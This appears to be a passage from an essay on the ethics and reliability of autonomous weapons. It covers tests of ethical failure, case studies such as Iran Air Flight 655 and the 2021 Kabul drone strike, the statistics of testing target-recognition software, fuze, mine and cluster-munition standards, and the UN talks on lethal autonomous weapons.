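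Proportionality gives military gain some weight against civilian deaths, but no gain permits targeting civilians or skipping feasible precautions. For an operational limit, the value of the mission is the only consideration.

The mine-clearing robot falls in between. Its designers owe reliability to soldiers, who accept a good deal of risk when they enlist and whose commanders may order them to accept more. Suppose the robot finds 95 of every 100 mines. In a field of 20 mines, the chance that it leaves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A commander whose troops are under fire may still reasonably send them across. But if the maker knew the miss rate and the robot's screen shows only "cleared", neither the commander nor the troops have accepted that risk, because nobody told them about it. Missing a mine is then an operational failure, but the maker also failed ethically by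 not disclosing the miss rate.

Both kinds of limit often call for the same design. A missile that hits a harvester can't be used against a tank, and the explosion warns the tank crews. Better target recognition therefore helps both the commander and the farmer, up to a point. The fifty aircraft in the earlier example make 5,000 attacks and kill five civilians by mistake. If a missile costs $150,000, those mistakes waste $750,000. An improvement that prevented all five for $20 million would be a bad purchase for anyone who cared only about destroying tanks. Designers who take more care than the military benefit justifies do so to protect the farmer.

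### Harm and law

The simplest test for an ethical failure is whether it harmed someone who was not liable to attack. In the ethics of war, people are liable to attack if they have lost their ordinary protection from it, usually because they are fighting. The tank crews are liable, but the farmer is not. The test works best in a case like the harvester, where an investigator can reach a verdict without reading the specification or finding out what the operator was thinking.

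The test also counts events that wrong nobody as ethical failures. If lightning brings down a well-maintained aircraft and the wreck kills a shepherd, the shepherd was not liable to attack, but perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The opposite problem, that the test can miss ethical failures, is more serious. Suppose the aircraft fires at the harvester, but a faulty fuse keeps the warhead from exploding. Nobody is hurt, so there is no ethical failure under this test, yet the designers took exactly the same care as they would have taken had the farmer died. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck.

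The test needs a small change to cover friendly fire. A soldier is liable to attack by the enemy but not by comrades, so the test has to specify whose attack a person is liable to.

A second test is whether somebody broke a rule of war. Its great advantage is that states have written the rules down and agreed to them, so a commander can't dismiss them as one philosopher's opinion. The strongest example is a tank crew that has climbed out with its hands up. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who are recognisably surrendering, so if the aircraft kills the crew, the contract's failure to mention surrender is no defence.

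However, lawyers judge attackers on the information they had at the time. This is fair to the attackers, but on an unmanned system most of that information depends on the design. If the screen shows a harvester as a tank, an operator who fires in good faith may have broken no rule, and a worse display excuses more such mistakes. Even a weapon that has passed its legal review may sometimes mislead its operators. The law of war also does little for the soldiers in the minefield, because its rules mostly protect civilians and the other side.

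A lawyer could answer that the duty to take feasible precautions begins long before the attack, with the choice of sensors, staff and procedures. On that reading, fielding a display that officials know is misleading could itself be a breach. But this argument depends on what they knew or should have known, which is a test of foresight.

### Foresight, and accidents that nobody can predict

Under the foresight test, a failure is ethical if the people who designed or approved the system could have foreseen it and reduced the risk. This is close to what courts call negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand put it as a formula. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

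B < P × L

For the harvester, B is the improvement's $20 million cost, and whether leaving it out is negligent depends on whose losses the analyst includes in L. The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at more than $13 million when it judges whether a road safety measure is worth the money. At that rate, the five expected deaths come to over $65 million, so leaving the improvement out is negligent. If L includes only wasted missiles, P × L is $750,000, and leaving it out is not negligent.

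Many people will object to putting any price on the farmer's life. Sparrow makes a related objection to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that autonomous weapons need only be more careful than human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse this by saying that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that the right standard for negligent or deliberate killing is perfection. That is a reasonable standard for a soldier's choices, but no sensor meets it, so someone still has to decide whether to use a sensor with a known error rate in war.

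The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument for judging that decision instead of the individual accident. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, describes technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the operators neither expect nor see. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly triggers the next and leaves no slack in which to stop. When a system has both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. Extra safeguards help only to a limited extent, because each adds parts and interactions. Perrow therefore thought it largely pointless to hunt for the operator who erred. He thought it more useful to ask whether to have the system at all, and he concluded that we should not have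 nuclear power or nuclear weapons.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, applied this to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Their software is complex, it can act faster than a person can intervene, and enemies deliberately create situations that its designers never tested. Scharre adds that, unlike human soldiers, all copies of a program have the same flaw, so one unforeseen situation can make a whole fleet go wrong at once. He recommends that officials consider how much damage a weapon could do before a person regained control, as well as how often it is likely to fail.

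If one in a thousand attacks by the harvester fleet kills a civilian, the chance of at least one such death in 5,000 attacks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. An official who approves the fleet can therefore be nearly certain that somebody will die, even though nobody can foresee which farmer it will be or where.

Other researchers think Perrow was too gloomy. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents for how dangerous they are. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which junior staff report mistakes. Their work shows that inevitable accidents can still be rare, which doesn't refute Perrow because he never said how often normal accidents would happen. However, carrier crews practise the same landings every day, while a weapon may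 first encounter an enemy's new tactic in battle.

An engineer who skipped a test could also use Perrow's argument as an excuse, saying that accidents are normal. The argument helps only those who did the feasible work, and it shifts responsibility for the remaining risk to the people who approved the system.

The other difficulty is hindsight, which can make any old memo look like a clear warning after an accident. A fair investigator therefore gives most weight to warnings that somebody received before the accident and could have acted on.

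### Control

Under the control test, a failure is ethical if no person could decide on the use of force or answer for it afterwards. Suppose the radio link is dead, the six tanks have scattered, and the software targets a vehicle that the operator never saw. If the vehicle is a harvester, the operator, the commander and the programmer will each have a reasonable excuse. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

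However, someone can be answerable for harm that nobody decided to cause. This may have been true at Lohatla, where nobody decided to fire on the neighbouring crews. A lack of control is also not always wrong. For example, nobody can call back an ordinary artillery shell once a gunner has fired it.

The more important objection is that a person may have only nominal control. Sparrow requires a human to decide whether an unmanned system uses lethal force, but adds that the system must give that person enough information to judge reliably, perhaps from an independent source. An operator who has thirty seconds and inaccurate information still makes the decision, so the system passes the control test.

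### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. In the official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, Fogarty (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the crew could have seen.

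Although the ship had a crew, its Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, raises the same problem as an unmanned weapon, because people decided to kill based on what a machine showed them. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout, recording a steady climb and a civilian identification code, but the crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving at them.

That belief began with the receiver for identification codes, which did not automatically follow the aircraft selected on the console. An operator selected the airliner soon after take-off but did not move the receiver by hand for almost 90 seconds. It stayed pointed at the area around the airfield and probably picked up the code of a military aircraft parked there. Another crew member then began calling out that the airliner was losing height, although that crew member's readout would have shown it climbing.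 The officer advising the captain on air threats repeated this without checking his own console. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time he was also fighting the gunboats, one of the ship's guns had fouled, and a hard turn at 30 knots had heeled the ship over. Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which members who were sure of an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

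Under the harm test this was an ethical failure, because the passengers were not liable to attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Even if he was right, the fault of Iranian officials would not weaken the passengers' claim not to be attacked.

The legal and control tests give the opposite result. Fogarty found that the captain had acted within the rules of engagement on the information he had, and that no American had been negligent or culpable. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure, but the defense secretary ordered it withdrawn. It was clear who had decided to fire, because the captain turned the firing key himself. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims,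 without admitting legal liability.

The case against the design is strong on foresight. A receiver that stays behind when its target moves and a main display without altitude are likely to mislead people in a hurry, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy re-examine both. He also observed that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Twelve commercial air routes crossed the southern Gulf and the strait, so the mismatch between the equipment and the area could have been seen without an accident.

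Crowe defended the decision to send the ship at all. Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles, and an Aegis cruiser was the best available defence against them. That is a serious answer to the question Perrow would ask, and it may well justify sending the cruiser, but it doesn't explain why the captain had no live altitude on his main screens.

The crew's mistake also persisted after the battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the airliner had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The ship's tapes already held the correct data.

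### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a residential compound. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children, the youngest aged two.

These deaths resulted from people misinterpreting drone video, not from equipment failure. As many as six Reaper drones had tracked the car for eight hours, according to Geographical Imaginations (2023), a set of lecture slides on air strikes, and the missile hit the car its operators had aimed at. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a strike cell in Qatar that made one assumption after another during the day. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said at a briefing broadcast by CNN (2021)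 that in 36 hours leaders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and that some of it conflicted with the drone observations.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises an inquiry by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication, and confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). As on the Vincennes, the equipment had recorded the crucial information before anyone fired. CBS News reported that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in real time.

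Said called the strike "an honest mistake", and a later CBS News report quotes him as saying that it was not "unreasonable" to see the car as a threat. Three days before the strike, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union said in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality". Said and Shamsi could both be right, because people can honestly hold a belief they formed badly. The legal test, as Said applied it, mostly concerned what the personnel believed.

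The foresight test is harder on the institution. Said recommended better sharing of information during a strike, a review of how crews check for civilians, and procedures against confirmation bias. Navy specialists had described much the same error after the Vincennes, 33 years earlier. The ship's captain had under four minutes, but the strike cell had most of a day, enough time to assign one person to argue that the driver was innocent.

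Sparrow argued in 2008 that operators who are in no danger should err on the side of caution, and that designers can therefore build in more checks. He allowed an exception where other friendly forces are at risk. Thousands of people at the airport seemed to be at risk, so the cell could not simply wait for certainty. That justified a time limit on checking, but hardly justified skipping it.

Whether anyone had control depends on what "answer for it" means. Geographical Imaginations records that the commander of the strike cell held delegated authority for air strikes, but the ground commander at the airport, Major General Christopher Donahue, gave the final authorisation for this one. McKenzie then took full responsibility in public, as the US Department of Defense reported, so in that sense a general did answer for the strike. In December, however, a Pentagon spokesman said he expected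 no "personal accountability" for it, according to Army Times' *No military personnel will be punished for Afghanistan air strike* (2021). If answering for a death means more than a statement at a briefing, it is doubtful that anyone did.

Officials also did wrong after the strike, and a better drone would not have prevented it. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) reports that the military knew of civilian casualties by two o'clock the next morning, but the Pentagon did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

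### A near miss and a friendly-fire death

Fogarty's report also describes a near miss. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halyburton sent almost continuous radio challenges to an aircraft landing at Dubai. British Airways Flight 147 answered, turned as the ship directed, and at once came dangerously close to another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally and the American embassy apologised. Nobody was hurt, so under the harm test this was not an ethical failure. But the Navy now had a written warning that its challenges could endanger airliners. Fogarty found that in July the wording of American ships' challenges still did not make clear to pilots which aircraft was being addressed.

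In a friendly-fire strike on 6 April 2011, a missile from a Predator drone killed Marine Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast in Sangin, Afghanistan, after comrades mistook them for Taliban fighters. According to the military's investigation, which the Los Angeles Times reported on that year, analysts watching the video from another site had doubts about who the figures were, but neither the drone's crew nor the Marine officers on the ground knew of those doubts. The investigators found nobody culpably negligent. Poor communication around drone video was already a known danger, because in 2010 another military inquiry had partly blamed a Predator crew's inaccurate reporting for an attack that killed as many as 23 civilians in Uruzgan.

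The table shows which tests would class each case as an ethical failure.

| Case | Harm | Law | Foresight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halyburton near miss, 1988 | No | No known breach | Yes | No |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Yes | No, according to Fogarty | Yes | No, the captain decided |
| Sangin, 2011 | Yes | No known breach | Probably | No |
| Kabul, 2021 | Yes | No, according to Said | Yes | Only if answering means facing consequences |

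The legal column is somewhat suspect because the US military was investigating itself in the two cases with an official finding. The foresight column is also somewhat suspect, because failures are easy to call foreseeable in hindsight. The evidence of foresight is firmest for Flight 655, because the Halyburton protest came before the shootdown. Harm and foresight work best as tests when used together, because we need to know both who has a complaint and whom they can fairly complain about.

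### When the machine works as designed

Suppose a weapon works exactly as its designers intended and hits a lawful target with no civilians nearby. Under these tests, this isn't an ethical failure as long as somebody is answerable for the launch. Some philosophers think the killing could still be wrong if a machine chose the person who died.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that taking a life is justifiable only if a human being has considered the decision, and that the rights to life and due process therefore create a duty not to delegate that decision to an automated process. Similarly, a program that predicted criminal verdicts would not give defendants a trial, even if its predictions were always correct.

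Sparrow starts from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that, even in war, anything we intentionally do to other people must be directed at them as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy, or spares someone for being a civilian, has some relation to that individual. Sparrow argues that this relation appears to be missing when a robot selects the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether that particular person should die.

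Sparrow then raises a powerful objection to his own argument, which is that the robot may be only a tool and the officer who launches it the killer. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If those weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, a robot could be too. Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing, which is hard to maintain about a machine that is not a moral agent.

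Sparrow's fallback argument rests on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people generally understand by it. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and infers that people see such killing as treating a human being like vermin. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against these weapons much weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it can still support a treaty.

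Shared attitudes are a shaky basis for condemning autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who later ran the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, reported survey experiments in 2016 in which opposition to the weapons fell when respondents read that they would protect American troops. If the wrong depends on attitudes that change with the wording of a survey, it is odd to call the weapons evil in themselves. Sparrow's best answer is that people once accepted chemical weapons too, and the world came to regard them as unacceptable only after long argument.

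Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether a person or a machine picked the target. Sparrow can accept this, because he objects to what the killing expresses, not to how much it hurts. Arkin's argument is harder to answer. If machines did kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting that a human choose the target would lead to more civilian deaths, and the civilians at risk might well care more about surviving than about being respected.

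The Kabul strike is awkward for both sides. People watched Ahmadi for eight hours and deliberated about him, but this did not save him, so human judgement does not guarantee that anyone sees the person on the screen. Asaro could reply that the strike cell at least owed Ahmadi proper attention, and that his family can identify who failed to give it. That reply explains well what went wrong in Kabul, but it does not show that a machine that never made such mistakes would wrong the enemy soldiers it killed.

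The objection has limited force for the armed aircraft and its six tanks, because an operator has looked at the formation and chosen to attack it. That gives the operator about as much of a relation with the enemy as a distant gunner has. Sparrow's own definition of an autonomous weapon requires some uncertainty about what it will attack even when it works perfectly, and there is little uncertainty while the tanks stay together. If they scatter after the link drops and the software keeps searching for targets, the uncertainty grows and the objection becomes stronger. The objection applies fully to a weapon that finds its own human targets from the start. If Asaro is right about such a weapon, making it more reliable would not remove the wrong.

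## How reliable a weapon has to be

In the case of the armed aircraft and its six tanks, better reliability means that fewer farmers die because the software mistakes fewer vehicles for tanks. Someone has to decide how many such mistakes are acceptable, and someone then has to show that the weapon makes no more than that.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

A programme office might require that 95 aircraft in 100 finish a five-hour flight in temperate weather without a fault that ends the mission. If such faults occur at random, the chance of flying t hours without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the average number of flying hours between them. The aircraft must therefore average about 100 flying hours between such faults.

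A missile works only if every stage works. If 99 in 100 leave the rail, 95 in 100 of those reach the target and 98 in 100 of those explode, the missile's reliability is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92 per cent. A commander who finds that too low can fire two missiles at each target, which raises the chance that at least one works to more than 99 per cent.

Firing a second missile does not help the farmer. The 92 per cent figure counts every failure the same, whether the missile drops into a ditch or hits a bus. If one missile in a thousand strikes a bystander, firing two at every tank instead of one nearly doubles the risk to bystanders. Commanders can make up for operational unreliability by firing extra missiles, but this makes ethical unreliability worse, so designers need a separate figure for the failure modes that hurt people.

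Directive 3000.09 contains no figure of either kind. It calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It assigns the under secretary of defense for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. "Confidence" has a definite meaning in statistics, and establishing it for rare failures takes a lot of testing.

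### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose the software picks a wrong vehicle in a fraction p of attacks. The chance of n attacks in a row without a mistake is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers want to know how bad the software could be and still have produced it. They usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

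(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, testers who run 300 trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The table shows what testing would require to establish other limits if every trial used up a $150,000 missile.

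| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost in missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $45 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $450 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $450 billion |

A test run without mistakes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. The fifty aircraft in the earlier example kill one civilian in every thousand attacks, yet their software would complete 300 trials without a mistake about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If testers see one mistake, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 475 trials to support the same 1 per cent bound.

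Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars kill no more people per mile than American drivers do.

Target-recognition software is easier to test than a missile because testers can run it on recorded video without firing anything. Three million trials might cost very little. But the results predict how the software will perform in battle only to the extent that the recordings resemble battle conditions.

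### When conditions shift

The rule of three holds only if testers draw their trials from the same mix of conditions in which the weapon will be used. Testers can match the temperatures and vibration that a latch will undergo, but nobody can list every condition that matters for a program trained on photographs to recognize tanks, because it may rely on the dust behind the tracks or the angle of the sun.

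Suppose the program errs in 0.1 per cent of cases in the desert and 5 per cent on farmland at harvest time. If 1 per cent of the test recordings show such farmland and the rest show desert, its overall error rate in the tests is about 0.15 per cent. If the war then moves to farmland at harvest time, the error rate rises to 5 per cent, more than thirty times the rate in the tests, even though the test results were accurate.

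An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the program fails. A tester who samples 3,000 scenes may never see a tank parked under a combine harvester's canopy, but a tank crew that discovers the trick will use it every day. From then on, a program working as designed may attack harvesters or ignore tanks.

If engineers retrain the program to recognise harvesters, the new program may make a mistake about ambulances that the old one didn't, so strictly the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Engineers can rerun the old recordings, but these mostly reveal abilities that the program has lost, and a new mistake may involve something that nobody recorded. Directive 3000.09 requires more testing after changes to a weapon, and monitoring for changes in its surroundings that call for further tests, but it does not specify how much testing would be enough. In the 2021 guide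 to unmanned systems, the Department of Defense conceded that test and safety techniques "will need to advance".

### Ten military vehicles in a thousand

Even correct error rates can mislead an operator who doesn't know how common the targets are. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are moving through a district and 10 of them are military. The software detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On average it flags 9.5 military vehicles (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 civilian ones (0.02 × 990). The contractor can truthfully advertise 95 per cent detection, but only about a third of the flagged vehicles are military.

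If half of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same software would flag 475 of them correctly and 10 civilian vehicles by mistake, so 98 per cent of its identifications would be right. The operator's approval of a particular tank formation matters so much partly because it sends the software to a place where most of the vehicles are tanks. If the tanks scatter into town traffic, the software is no worse than before, but a vehicle it flags is much less likely to be a tank.

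Even if the software found all ten military vehicles in the town, two out of three flagged vehicles would still be civilian. For 19 in 20 flagged vehicles to be military, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, or one civilian vehicle in 2,000. To confirm that rate, by the rule of three, testers would need to show the software about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm. A person checking each flagged vehicle could catch many of the errors if they had time and an independent source of information.

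The odds also matter in law. Under Additional Protocol I, attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that the person is one. An identification with a one-in-three chance of being right leaves doubt under any interpretation of the rule, but an operator who sees only "95% accurate" on the screen won't know there is reason to doubt it.

### Fuzes, mines and bomblets

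Some older weapons rules set numerical limits on failure rates. The limits for fuzes, the devices that set off warheads, are among the strictest. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the fifth revision of the Pentagon's fuze safety standard, allowed a safety failure in no more than one fuze in a million before somebody deliberately started the arming sequence. For shells and other munitions fired from a tube, it allowed no more than one in ten thousand to arm before leaving the tube. *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017) has since replaced that edition.

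No laboratory fires the roughly three million fuzes it would take to verify a one-in-a-million failure rate by testing alone. The standard called for testers to verify the rates "to the extent practical" by test and analysis, and they rely mostly on analysis. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a conference briefing, First World War fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally. Designers in the Second World War began to require two mechanisms, each released by a different physical condition. In a shell, these might be the shock of firing and the spin. If each mechanism fails one time in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million, and testers can check each mechanism with about 3,000 trials.

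The calculation assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose one fuze in 100,000 leaves the factory with an assembly error that disables both. The failure rate is then about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, and testing each mechanism separately may never reveal it. NAWCWD, the US Navy's weapons laboratory at China Lake in California, gives these "common mode failures" their own heading in its guide to arming devices. They are a bigger problem for target recognition. Two programs trained on similar photographs will probably mistake the same harvester for a tank, so adding the second reduces errors far less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

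The fuze rates also apply only from manufacture until the munition is a safe distance away, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". During that period they protect the public too, such as when a truck carries shells through a town. But the one-in-a-million rule stops applying at about the point where people near the target start to be at risk.

Amended Protocol II, a treaty adopted in 1996 and later ratified by the United States, sets reliability limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver from a distance. States must design and build these mines so that no more than 10 per cent of those activated fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, usually a battery that runs down, and the two together must leave no more than one activated mine in a thousand working after 120 days. If 10 per cent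 of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up may therefore fail in only one in a hundred of those (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, but no more than 10 after 120 days.

A state whose mines are less reliable than the treaty requires breaks the treaty even if the mines never injure anyone. The rule therefore avoids the problem of moral luck that arose with the harm test. Its weakness is that the treaty prescribes no test procedure, so a state can judge its own mines by a lenient test.

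The United States set a reliability standard for cluster munitions, then relaxed it when it became inconvenient. Cluster shells and bombs release bomblets, or submunitions, and those that don't explode on landing can kill people for years. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Industry did not produce enough replacements in time, so in November 2017 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan removed the deadline and let commanders approve the older stock. New purchases must either meet the 1 per cent figure or have advanced features that reduce the danger from unexploded bomblets.

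In July 2023 President Biden waived a similar 1 per cent limit in American export law to send cluster shells to Ukraine. Pentagon officials said no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets would fail, while critics cited earlier estimates of 14 per cent or more for older types. A common version of the shell holds 72 bomblets, so a thousand shells would leave about 1,700 unexploded at the Pentagon's rate and about 10,000 at the critics' rate. Ukraine's government had asked for the shells and promised not to fire them into cities and to record where it used them. A government has more right than a foreign general to accept risks for its own people, though not all the farmers who will plough the shelled fields agreed to it.

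Bomblets tend to fail more often in war than in tests. Israel's M85 bomblet has a self-destruct device, and its failure rate in the makers' tests was well below 1 per cent. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines, estimated from the unexploded bomblets on the ground that about 10 per cent had failed. If the failure rate of a simple device can differ this much between tests and war, good test results for recognition software deserve at least as much suspicion.

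### Rockets over Zagreb

Judges convicted Milan Martić, who was president of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, largely because of a weapon's inaccuracy. On 2 and 3 May 1995, after a Croatian offensive, his forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb on his orders, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. The Orkan is unguided, and each rocket in the attack carried 288 bomblets. The crews fired from close to the rocket's maximum range of 50 kilometres, at which it could land about 1,000 metres from its aiming point.

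Martić's defence pointed to military targets in the city, among them the defence ministry. In 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court in The Hague, held that these made no difference, because the Orkan could not hit a specific target at that range. It found the Orkan to be an indiscriminate weapon whose use in a densely populated area would cause severe casualties, and sentenced Martić to 35 years for this and other crimes. The appeal judges left the sentence unchanged in 2008.

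A rough calculation supports the trial judges. A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 314 hectares, and one rocket's bomblets cover about two. If rockets fell evenly across the circle, about one in 157 would cover the ministry. Real rockets bunch towards the middle, so the odds would be somewhat better, but most of the bomblets would still fall on other people.

Every rocket may have worked as its makers intended, with no malfunction in the engineering sense. The same scatter could have been lawful against an armoured column in open country. The attack was criminal because the rockets were known to be inaccurate and were fired into a crowded city.

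The tribunal had less success when it tried to set a numerical standard for accuracy. In 2011, trial judges in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The next year, the appeal judges rejected that standard because the trial judges had not explained where it came from, and they acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. A court needs test data to justify such a standard, and the army that owns the weapon usually holds that data.

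Martić's case suggests that a lawyer should judge the error rates of recognition software by where the weapon will be used. In the district with ten military vehicles in a thousand, a weapon that attacked whatever it flagged would hit two civilian vehicles for every military one, which would be very hard to defend. The same software might pass review if it were used against a column that is half military. A legal review that approves the software without also approving the surroundings therefore omits the most important factor.

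### Safer than whom?

When no rule sets a reliability figure, writers on military robots usually judge the weapon by comparison. Sparrow compares it with a crewed system that does the same job, Arkin compares it with a human soldier, and lawyers who start from the duty of precaution ask for whatever is feasible. These standards differ on whose safety counts.

Sparrow's comparison is easiest to apply to accidents, because armed forces have long records of them. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that more than 400 large American military drones had crashed in major accidents since 2001 and that none of the crashes had killed anyone. An officer could call that record poor because of the aircraft lost, or excellent because no one died. The judgment depends on whether the officer counts the risk that pilots would have faced in crewed aircraft.

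Suppose that in every thousand attacks a crewed aircraft kills two civilians by mistake and loses one pilot, while an unmanned one kills three civilians and loses nobody. Counting all deaths together makes them equally safe, but the unmanned aircraft kills 50% more civilians. The designers owe the limit on mistaken killings to the civilians, so saving pilots' lives doesn't justify relaxing it. Civilian and pilot deaths should be compared separately, and on that basis the unmanned aircraft fails.

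The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and General Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers can come before its duty to civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care around enemy civilians as around their own. Kasher and Yadlin's view is somewhat persuasive when a soldier must walk into a building, but much less so when a machine takes the soldier's place, although troops being shelled by tanks still have a claim to protection.

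Arkin considers the people in front of the weapon. To show how low the human standard can be, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. A machine has no anger and no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire for longer. But the survey measured mistreatment, while the harvester dies because of a recognition error. A machine can mistreat civilians far less often than soldiers do and still misidentify them more often.

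Arkin's standard is also flawed because it counts mistakes per attack and leaves out the number of attacks. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but commanders use it five times as often because it risks none of their own people, it will kill two and a half times as many bystanders.

Requiring as much reliability as is feasible avoids having to pick a human benchmark. If a $20 million improvement would save five farmers, the designers can't skip it merely because their aircraft is already more reliable than a crewed one. In principle, the standard counts everyone a precaution could protect. But the law of armed conflict defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a service under time pressure will find fewer precautions feasible than one at peace. The standard also sets no minimum level of reliability,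 and the Orkan's crews might have been as accurate as anyone could be with that weapon at 50 kilometres.

The most defensible requirement combines two of these standards. The weapon should be no more dangerous to any group of people than the crewed alternative, and its designers should then make any further improvements that are feasible. A weapon that fails the first condition in a given setting should not be used there, even if its designers have made every feasible improvement.

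### "Reliable" and "predictable" in the UN draft

States are arguing over whether an international text should require reliability at all. The talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the mine protocol belongs. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, used neither "reliable" nor "predictable". It would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also called for states to test weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that their capabilities and limits are understood.

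By 3 September 2026 the draft included the two words, along with "traceable", which means that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's session, the chair explained that some delegations did not see these as agreed terms of humanitarian law, while many others thought the paragraph very important.

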